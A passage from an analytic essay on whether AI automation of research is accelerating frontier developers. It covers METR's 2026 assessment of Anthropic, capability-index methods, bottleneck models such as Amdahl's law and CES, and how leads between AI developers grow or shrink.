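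Even a correct figure for output per researcher would not measure how much the company as a whole has sped up, because researchers share a limited amount of compute. A better measure would be algorithmic progress, the reduction in compute needed to reach a given capability. METR obtained Anthropic's internal data on this but could not publish its estimates.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough study of the question so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it at the company. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training, compute, headcount, AI agent use and unreleased models' benchmark scores.

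METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project accepted this estimate, though they still disagreed about the evidence.

METR's researchers had not expected a clear acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, explains that research runs into diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a clear acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in something else. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The finding is a little more credible because investigators who expect no acceleration are less likely to read one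 into ambiguous data.

This is difficult to check, however. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free use of its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities midway through the process. None of this undermines the main estimate, but Anthropic decided what the investigators could see.

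### How the index works

The estimate rests largely on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index is necessary because no single benchmark stays useful for long enough. A test that was difficult in 2024 may be trivial in 2026, and every 2024 model would have scored near zero on a test that is useful in 2026.

Epoch AI's solution comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. The formula predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

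1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>),

where *C* is the capability of the model, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark and *α* is a number that says how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A program starts with a table of scores, many of them missing, and looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that fit the known scores best. Models that took both an old test and a new one tie the two together.

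Some benchmark scores need to be corrected for lucky guesses before they are used to measure progress. Epoch AI did this for one benchmark when it tested whether progress had accelerated across the industry, using the formula (score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate). If guessing earns 25 per cent and the maximum is 100 per cent, a score of 40 per cent becomes 20 per cent.

The formula also explains why scores near the top carry little information. With *α* = 1, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty of the test scores 73 per cent. At two units it scores 88 per cent, at three 95 and at four 98. The step from three units to four adds only three points, compared with 15 for the step from one to two, and a few faulty questions could hide so small a gain. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to the maximum.

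Points on the index have no meaning of their own, so METR compared how fast scores rose. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes about two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. This conversion assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, which nobody can check independently.

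### What unreleased models add

Anthropic's statements before November were more cautious. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

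Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a dramatic acceleration in AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

According to thezvi, the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave an estimate of at least 1.5, which does not rule out a doubling. A later document, for the smaller model Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR arrived at 1.9 because it added new models that Anthropic had not released, including three codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

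Such an estimate normally changes as new models arrive. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year, and six months after the pace changed, the best model scores 12 points higher. That suggests a rate of 24 points a year, or 1.6 times the old one. If the measurement could be wrong by 3 points either way, the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2. After a full year at the same pace, the same error would shift the multiple by only 0.2. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic had less than a year of data since the change, so it could not easily tell a sustained doubling from a few good models.

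The newest models may add less information than the same number of unrelated models would. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, so they may be different versions of the same underlying models. The gaps between them are under two points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

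dprkay also considered whether progress had really changed speed, or whether it had jumped once when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model. A jump would lift every later model by the same amount without making the next improvement come any sooner. dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a jump alone, but finds that they fit well with a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

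Other choices change the result even more. Bot Mutiny reports that the multiple ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. To explain that lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

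| Data and method | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 (interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's estimate in the Haiku 5.5 document | 1.7 |
| Separate allowance for a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Full range of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

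Every figure is above 1, so Anthropic's progress probably accelerated. The case for a full doubling depends more heavily on the choice of models and on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### How much of it is due to AI

A faster rate of improvement may have causes other than automation. Anthropic might have bought more chips, hired better people or found one very good idea.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Ordinary growth in compute cannot explain it either, because it was already contributing to the earlier rate. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but it calls this very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

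If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, automation alone raised it to about 1.7. This is the best available estimate of *s* for a frontier developer, relative to a period when AI already gave some help. The same calculation gives about 1.2 using METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the total, and 2.6 using its upper figure of 3.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's findings with a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short notes begun that year. Frontier progress had already doubled in speed once, in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. That change appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's change came in late 2025 and looks similar, with a sudden doubling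 and roughly steady progress before and after.

Nobody credited AI coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents of that time were not good enough. Each company doubled its pace once, at a different time. If a second cause had doubled the speed again, the frontier might have become four times as fast, but it has not. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may have come from the same improvement in training that caused the 2024 acceleration, arriving a year later.

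This explanation fits the public scores well, and METR's remark about late 2025 partly supports it. But METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning and on how much progress came from particular staff, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Future models should help decide between the two explanations. A new training method would probably raise the rate of progress once, whereas automation should keep raising it as the models that do the work improve. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, but too little data has been published to show this.

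If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic sped up largely by catching up with a rival's method. Its acceleration then provides very little evidence about what advantage automation gives the developer that uses it first.

### Benchmarks and real research

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Most research decisions can't be graded this way, so the AECI may exaggerate progress in the work that developers most want to automate. But METR notes that AECI growth has at times understated the growth of real-world effects.

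The technologist Ramez Naam thinks exaggeration is the larger problem. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he examines METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Influential forecasts extend the trend in time horizons to predict that AI systems will soon complete tasks that take people years. Naam compares the trend with data OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the systems manage much shorter tasks in practice.

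The comparison over time casts more doubt on the forecasts. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend. Naam attributes the difference to benchmark designers choosing tasks with a clear right answer, which leaves out much of what makes ordinary work difficult, such as vague instructions and goals that change halfway through.

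This is a strong objection to forecasts that treat a benchmark score as a measure of how much research an AI system could do by itself, but a weaker one to METR's estimate for Anthropic. A company can double its pace with systems that handle only short tasks if those tasks used to take up much of its researchers' time. Naam also uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. AI may be more useful at one company than at the other.

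Measurement is also becoming harder for METR. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's evaluations of public models, and the rest of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Better public tests would still not cover the unreleased models on which the estimate for Anthropic partly depends.

### Only one company

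Nobody has published an assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind with access like METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but that is a goal, not a measure of how much faster the company works now. Its data on real tasks show what AI systems can do for its staff, but not how quickly its models would have improved without that help.

When METR's report came out on 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of its conclusions and promised a company analysis of the speed of progress "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat. It could supply some of the missing evidence, but it would cover only one developer.

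Suppose automation has made Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as before. If it has sped up Anthropic's closest rival by the same factor, neither has gained an advantage in pace. If the rival is only 1.3 times as fast as before, Anthropic is pulling ahead each year by the equivalent of almost five months of progress at the old pace. If the rival is twice as fast, Anthropic is losing ground. Public benchmark scores cannot show which is happening, because they leave out the newest internal models and do not separate the effect of automation from that of chips, staff and new training methods. To find out, someone would have to study several developers over the same months, score their unreleased models on one index, and have enough access to each to work out why its pace had changed.

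## How a speed-up turns into a lead

A developer that automates its research gains on a rival only until the rival automates too. To work out how much it can gain, measure capability in months of progress at the pace before automation. Suppose the leader starts *L* months ahead, automates, and then progresses *s* times as fast. The follower automates *T* months later and gets the same speed-up. In those *T* months the leader makes *sT* months' worth of old-pace progress while the follower makes *T*, so the capability gap grows from *L* to

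*L* + (*s* − 1)*T*.

After that, both developers move at the same speed and the gap stays as it is. But the follower now makes *s* months' worth of old-pace progress in every calendar month, so it reaches the leader's current capability after

(*L* + (*s* − 1)*T*) / *s*

calendar months. That is the lead. The table gives an illustration with *L* = 4 and *s* = 2. Its last column assumes that, at the old pace, the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months.

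| Follower automates | Gap in months of old-pace progress | Lead in calendar months | Leader's task length divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time (*T* = 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 months later | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 months later | 16 | 8 | 16 |

If both developers automate on the same day, the lead falls from four months to two, because the follower covers the same distance in half the time. To keep a four-month lead, the leader needs the follower to automate at least four months after it does. The leader could also lose its lead entirely, since the developer with the best models is not always the first to automate. A follower that automated four months before the leader would catch up.

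The lead also equals *L*/*s* + *T*(1 − 1/*s*), a weighted average of the old lead and the delay in automating. The delay's weight grows with *s*. With *s* = 10 and a follower 12 months late, the lead is 11.2 months, of which the original four-month lead contributes only 0.4. With *s* = 1.7, the rough estimate for Anthropic derived from METR's findings, the same follower would be 7.3 months behind.

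### The same delay, a wider gap

In the middle row of the table, the follower does everything the leader did, including automating, four months later. Its lag in months never changes, but the gap in capability doubles.

As long as the follower repeats the leader's path four months later, the gap between them is the progress the leader made in its latest four months, whatever the pattern of progress.

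A real follower may do better than one that repeats the leader's path. It can skip the leader's failed experiments if it learns which ones failed, and it may be able to copy or steal results. It may also do worse, for example if it has fewer chips.

### Must a small lead keep growing?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect far more from an early lead. They think that once AI systems can do most or all AI research, human ability will no longer limit progress, which will then compound very quickly. They expect AI to help design and produce better chips if chips or energy run short. Any gap between the leader and the others would then only grow, faster and faster, and even a small lead would become impossible to close. The paper cites an Anthropic pitch deck, reported by TechCrunch, in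 which the company predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025/26 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles.

The gap in software quality can grow while the lead, measured in time, stays the same. Suppose a developer's software doubles in quality in four months, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The follower starts on the same path four months after the leader, when the leader's software is twice as good. By the time the follower completes its third doubling, the leader has just completed its sixth, and its software is more than eight times as good as the follower's. But the follower is still four months behind. In this example the pace depends only on how good a developer's software is, so the follower speeds up just as the leader did.

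The gap cannot grow forever. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that, after full automation, software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it reached effective limits, which it equates with 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress. These figures are assumptions, but there must be some limit, and a follower four months behind would reach it four months after the leader.

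The lead keeps growing only if the follower is slower than the leader was at the same stage. A lasting shortage of compute could have this effect. If the leader progresses at twice the old pace and the follower never exceeds 1.5 times, the lead grows by four months every year. The follower might also get less from each unit of research because it has weaker staff or poorer records of past experiments. Or the leader might deny the follower something it needs to follow the same path, such as chips, access to strong coding models or, in the extreme case, permission to continue.

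The leader could gain an advantage in compute by using its better models to raise money. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which lead to better AI. They consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual companies. However, outside investors still fund most of AI companies' spending, so a follower can keep buying chips as long as investors believe in it, even if its product is second best.

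One version of the dominance argument does not need a growing lead. Amadori and colleagues quote Situational Awareness, which says that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive", because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from much more capable ones. This is consistent with the arithmetic, but it also means that the leader must act within those months, before the follower has equally capable systems.

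### Tasks that stay slow

So far *s* has been a number chosen for convenience. Amdahl's law sets an upper limit on it, because part of the work stays as slow as before. The table applies the law to four different shares of the work.

| Share of work that speeds up | *s* if that work goes 10 times faster | *s* if it goes 100 times faster | *s* if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
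| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people still do half the work at the old speed, how good the AI is hardly matters. Once AI does nearly all the work, small differences in the share automated matter a great deal. If AI works 100 times faster than people, a developer that has automated 99 per cent of the work progresses more than five times as fast as one that has automated 90 per cent. A follower that has automated nearly as much as the leader could therefore still fall behind quickly, though only until it automates the remaining tasks as well.

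*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI lets engineers work 1.6 times as fast but speeds up AI progress overall by a factor of only about 1.15. By Amdahl's law, this is what would happen if engineering took up about 35 per cent of development time. Even instant engineering would then give an *s* of only about 1.5. The essay also guesses that Anthropic gets a larger engineering speed-up from its internal models than OpenAI does, and that Google DeepMind gets much less, unless its staff are using Anthropic's models. If this is right, the main developers have different values of *s*, and the gaps between them change even if they all started automating at the same time.

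Amdahl's law treats the slow tasks as fixed, but in practice the division of work changes. Engineers who no longer write code can help with the remaining tasks, and better models can take over some of them. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce an intelligence explosion despite such bottlenecks. Whether AI systems will soon be able to choose a research direction or judge a strange result is a separate question that this work does not settle.

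### Experiments and training runs

Computers do some of the slow work. An AI system doing research can propose a thousand changes to a training method in an afternoon, but testing them takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. Running the AI system also takes compute. According to OpenAI, the share of its research compute used for internal coding work by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

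Economists often describe such a combination of inputs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Let *W* be the amount of research labour and *X* the amount of compute for experiments, both relative to today. If they have equal weight, the pace of progress is

(½*W*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*X*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>.

The parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. When ρ is below zero, both are essential, and adding labour alone cannot raise the pace above 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup> times today's. With ρ = −0.2, that limit is 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar factor, about 30, for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

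A factor of 30 would still fit a year's progress into 12 days. But the limit depends strongly on ρ. It is about 1,000 for ρ = −0.1, 4 for ρ = −0.5 and 2 for ρ = −1. Epoch AI, whose argument Forethought quotes, says it knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and ideas depend on each other in AI research. Two economists, Whitfill and Wu, tried to estimate this from how AI companies respond to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

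Much of the dispute is about how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a useful test takes one-hundredth of the compute of a frontier training run, and a developer has enough compute for 200 tests a year. More efficient algorithms do not raise that number if the developer uses them to train more capable frontier models and the tests have to grow to match. A workforce a thousand times larger would still have to share 200 tests. Chan and colleagues say that, on the limited data available, software progress alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments do have to grow with the frontier.

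It isn't clear that limited computing power for experiments would prevent a speed-up. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and a large AI workforce could look for ways to improve these predictions. It could also put more effort into choosing each experiment and analysing the results, or work on improvements that don't need to be tested on a trained model. But low-compute experiments may be a poor guide to what works at increasingly large scales.

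If compute for experiments is the main limit, being first to automate is worth less and owning more chips is worth more. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage over China at roughly tenfold in compute and about seven months in model capability. It quotes the chief executive of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as saying in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Seven months is a modest lead for ten times the compute, but a comparison between countries does not isolate the effect of compute, partly because Chinese developers also learn from American models.

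Slow training runs also limit the speed-up. Suppose that each generation of models takes nine months of research followed by a three-month run. If AI makes the research ten times faster, a generation takes 3.9 months instead of 12, which is a speed-up (*s*) of 3.1. Even if research took no time, *s* could not exceed 4.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, discuss ways around the delay caused by long training runs. Better algorithms have historically made experiments and training more efficient, so developers could make runs progressively shorter. But a developer that triples the efficiency of a three-month run can use the full gain either to get a model of the old quality in one month or to get a better one in three. Chan and colleagues mention another possible workaround, which is to keep improving a finished model through post-training,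 but they note that nobody knows how far this can go. Long runs also slow the follower. If it learns today about a method that works only in a model's first large training run, it may have to wait three months to get a model that uses it.

In passages quoted by thezvi, METR reported finding no evidence that algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would be significant bottlenecks at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But METR had changed its view several times as new information came in and was not confident in its latest assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that assessment.

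### Diminishing returns

Even with enough compute, discoveries become harder to make once researchers have found the easy ones. The returns to research effort, *r*, describe whether a growing AI workforce can make up for this. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> *W*<sup>λ</sup>.

Here *A* is the quality of the software and *W* is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. After full automation, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *W* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>, which rises over time if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is above 1.

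When progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research labour. Eth and Davidson compare these two rates across several areas of AI and computer science. In image recognition, the compute needed to run a system of a given quality fell to one-eighteenth between 2012 and 2017. If the number of researchers had grown eightfold in those years, *r* would be about 1.4. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so progress would accelerate after full automation.

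If growth in compute also made each of those researchers twice as productive, effective research effort would have grown 16-fold, and the estimate of *r* would fall to 1.04. Chan and colleagues warn that existing estimates are probably too high because they come from a period of rapidly growing compute. Some inventions, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, bring gains only at large scale. But most estimates also ignore improvements in post-training and in the software that lets a model use tools, which tends to make them too low.

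The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which uses the number of people who published papers in a field as a proxy for research labour. The 90 per cent credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill think that the debate rests on shaky data and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and suggest that a company could save money by using AI labour instead of people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

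Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that the pace of progress increases tenfold in about 17 months if *r* stays constant and nothing else slows progress. If λ were 0.7 and β were 1, each doubling would take longer than the last, and the nine doublings that take 17 months in their calculation would take about nine years.

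The value of λ is surprising because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, even though Chan and colleagues expect that extra researchers will sometimes duplicate each other's work. In the model, *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast. If both λ and β were half as large, *r* would be the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months instead of 17.

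In the same model, a difference in compute could turn into a growing lead. With λ = 1.40, a follower that can run only half as many AI researchers progresses at 38 per cent of the leader's pace at the same level of software. The nine doublings would take it about 45 months, so it would finish more than two years after the leader even if both started at the same time. But this result depends on the doubtful value of λ, and the model leaves out experiments.

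Eth and Davidson also expect a jump in pace before any of this acceleration, because a developer could soon run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The 17-month calculation starts from today's pace, so it does not include that jump. The model also may not apply to such large workforces. Economists have tested it on fields that grow by a few per cent a year, and some research problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers are available.

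### If the speed-up keeps growing

The estimates of *r* describe what happens after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could already sustain its own acceleration while people do part of the work. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1:

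- the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year;
- the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, which they put at 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the effect of capability on research productivity, which is the hardest to measure.

The last number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues use reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that each point has raised it by roughly 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and they see signs that this figure has recently been rising.

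A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9 per cent its strength is 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.59. Each improvement produces another 0.59 of an improvement, which produces 0.59 of that, and so on. If the elasticities stay constant, these add up to 1/(1 − 0.59), so in the long run algorithms improve about 2.4 times as fast as they would without the loop. At 12 per cent the multiple would be 4.5, and at 14 per cent it would be 11. As developers approach the threshold, small differences in how useful their models are to their own researchers can produce large differences in pace. A follower whose models become equally useful gets the same multiple, but until then it can fall far behind.

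Nobody can say with much confidence how close the threshold is. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and the estimates of algorithmic progress they list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. With tenfold progress and the other values unchanged, the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, below the present 9 per cent. The threshold would be higher if research effort has grown faster than they assume, as the 100-fold increase in OpenAI's use of AI for coding suggests. They note that AI companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems.

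Forecasters also disagree about how fast the speed-up will grow. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the coding uplift at 2 and modelled the part above 1 as growing exponentially. If that part doubled every six months, after 18 months coding would be nine times as fast as without AI. But if coding still accounted for only 35 per cent of development time, *s* would rise only from 1.2 to about 1.5. For *s* to keep growing, AI has to speed up the rest of the work too. Naam's finding that AI systems at OpenAI handle longer real tasks only slowly is a reason to doubt that this will happen on the forecasters' schedule.

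Suppose it does happen, and *s* rises from 2 to 9 in 18 months. A follower that starts six months behind and automates six months after the leader stays six months behind, but the gap grows from 6 to about 41 months when measured in progress at the old pace. If the follower had started a year behind and still automated six months after the leader, its lag would shrink towards six months. When *s* grows, the date a rival automates soon matters more than how far behind its models were at the start.

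The growth may also stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and think this will probably cause "growth spurts". If a chip's kernels run at 50 per cent of maximum efficiency, for example, perfect kernels can only double their efficiency. AI may make rapid progress on problems like this, where results are easy to check, and then slow down until there is progress on architectures, where results are harder to check. Suppose a leader six months ahead doubles its pace for one year and then returns to the old pace, and the follower has the same spurt half a year later. The gap grows from 6 to 12 months of old-pace progress, stays there until the leader's spurt ends, and returns to 6 half a year later.

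## How large leads are today and how rivals close them

Researchers have so far measured leads of about three to seven months. Most estimates compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months, or about 7 points.

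### Months behind and points behind

Researchers measure a lag in months by finding when a closed model first scored as high as a given open-weight model. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025, so Kimi was at least five months behind. The gap in points depends on the best closed model available at the time. On the day Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was 6 points ahead of it, and three days later GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap to almost 8.

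A lag of this kind measures a gap that has just closed. How long followers will take to match today's best closed model will be known only when one of them does. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates the difference with another index, from the company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51, matching a version of GPT that was 3.4 months old, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

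The lag is longer on narrower tests. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of hacking and cyber-defence skills, was six to seven months behind in October 2026. The lag was about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs. The lag may be longer on these tests because developers train their models on tasks similar to those in popular benchmarks, which makes followers look closer on those benchmarks than on unfamiliar tests.

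| Follower and leader | Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models | Epoch Capabilities Index, average | to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight and closed models | Epoch Capabilities Index, average | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
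| Open-weight and closed models | Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Comparisons between China and the United States give similar results, partly because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, puts American models "at least several months ahead" and calls such estimates uncertain. Transformer's figure was about seven months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and wants the US government to restrict them, so its account is not neutral. The paper also notes that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models to themselves. If this continues, open-weight models will no longer show how advanced China's best models are.

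The gaps between the leading American companies are smaller still. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI took first place with GPT-5 in August 2025. It lost first place to Google after 103 days, regained it after 23, lost it again after 70 and regained it after 14. The median time in first place was about seven weeks. OpenAI and Google were practically level for most of that time. For example, GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro by only 0.3 points, while the uncertainty interval for each score is about ten points wide.

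### What public scores leave out

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's August risk report revealed an unreleased "Model 2", which thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought was probably the best model in the world. Model 2 finished training in July, according to The Indian Express, and Anthropic had trained two successors by the end of October. Anthropic may therefore have finished two more models by the time rivals can compare their own with one of these.

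The lag between two developers' finished models is the lag between their public releases, plus the time the leader holds its model back, minus the time the follower holds back its own. For example, if an open-weight developer releases its model four months after a closed developer, and the closed developer waited three months before release while the open-weight developer waited one, the real lag is six months. If the follower waits longer than the leader, the real lag is shorter than the public one. Outsiders rarely know either waiting time.

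Developers can also do more with the same model than their customers can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, says AI companies use their systems with something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do. The figure is rhetorical rather than measured, but a developer that runs thousands of copies of a model on its own research has an advantage that benchmarks don't measure.

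### Have the gaps widened?

If automation gives the first developers to use it a growing advantage, gaps should have widened in 2025 and 2026. Before then, they had been shrinking. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek-R1, a capable open-weight counterpart to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came four months after it. The gap's later increase from three months to four could mean the trend is reversing, but the increase is small.

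The measured gap between closed and open-weight models is weak evidence of whether open-weight developers have shared the gains from automation, as a rough calculation shows. If closed developers had progressed 1.7 times as fast from October 2025 while open-weight developers stayed at the old pace, the closed developers would have gained nearly four extra months of old-pace progress by mid-March, the middle of the period that Edwards and Emberson averaged over. OpenAI's models gained about a point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so at that rate the gap would have grown from 7 points to about 11. The measured gap was 8, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap* gives its 90 per cent interval as 7 to 11. Even if open-weight developers had gained nothing from automation, the effect would have been barely detectable. The true effect in early 2026 was probably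 smaller, since the factor of 1.7 describes Anthropic in October and depends on its unreleased models.

The longer lags from the autumn don't establish whether the gap has grown either, because they come from different tests. Determining whether the lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks is an increase would require the same index for the previous year.

METR's acceleration multiple is 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers together, which is weak evidence that leads are widening. If the difference is real, Anthropic has accelerated more than the others. But a developer that starts behind narrows the gap before it opens a lead, and if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic spent part of the period catching up with OpenAI.

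Followers' models can also become much more useful while their lag stays the same. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Once a model is good enough for a task, being the best may add little. In October 2026 Epoch AI described how GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A closed model might have done it more cheaply, but the danger to unprotected users would have been much the same.

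### Renting the leader's model

The economist Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote a piece on recursive self-improvement for METR's *Notes*, doubts that automated research protects a lead. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, and then sells access to GPT-8. A rival could rent GPT-8, have it build GPT-9, and move ahead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

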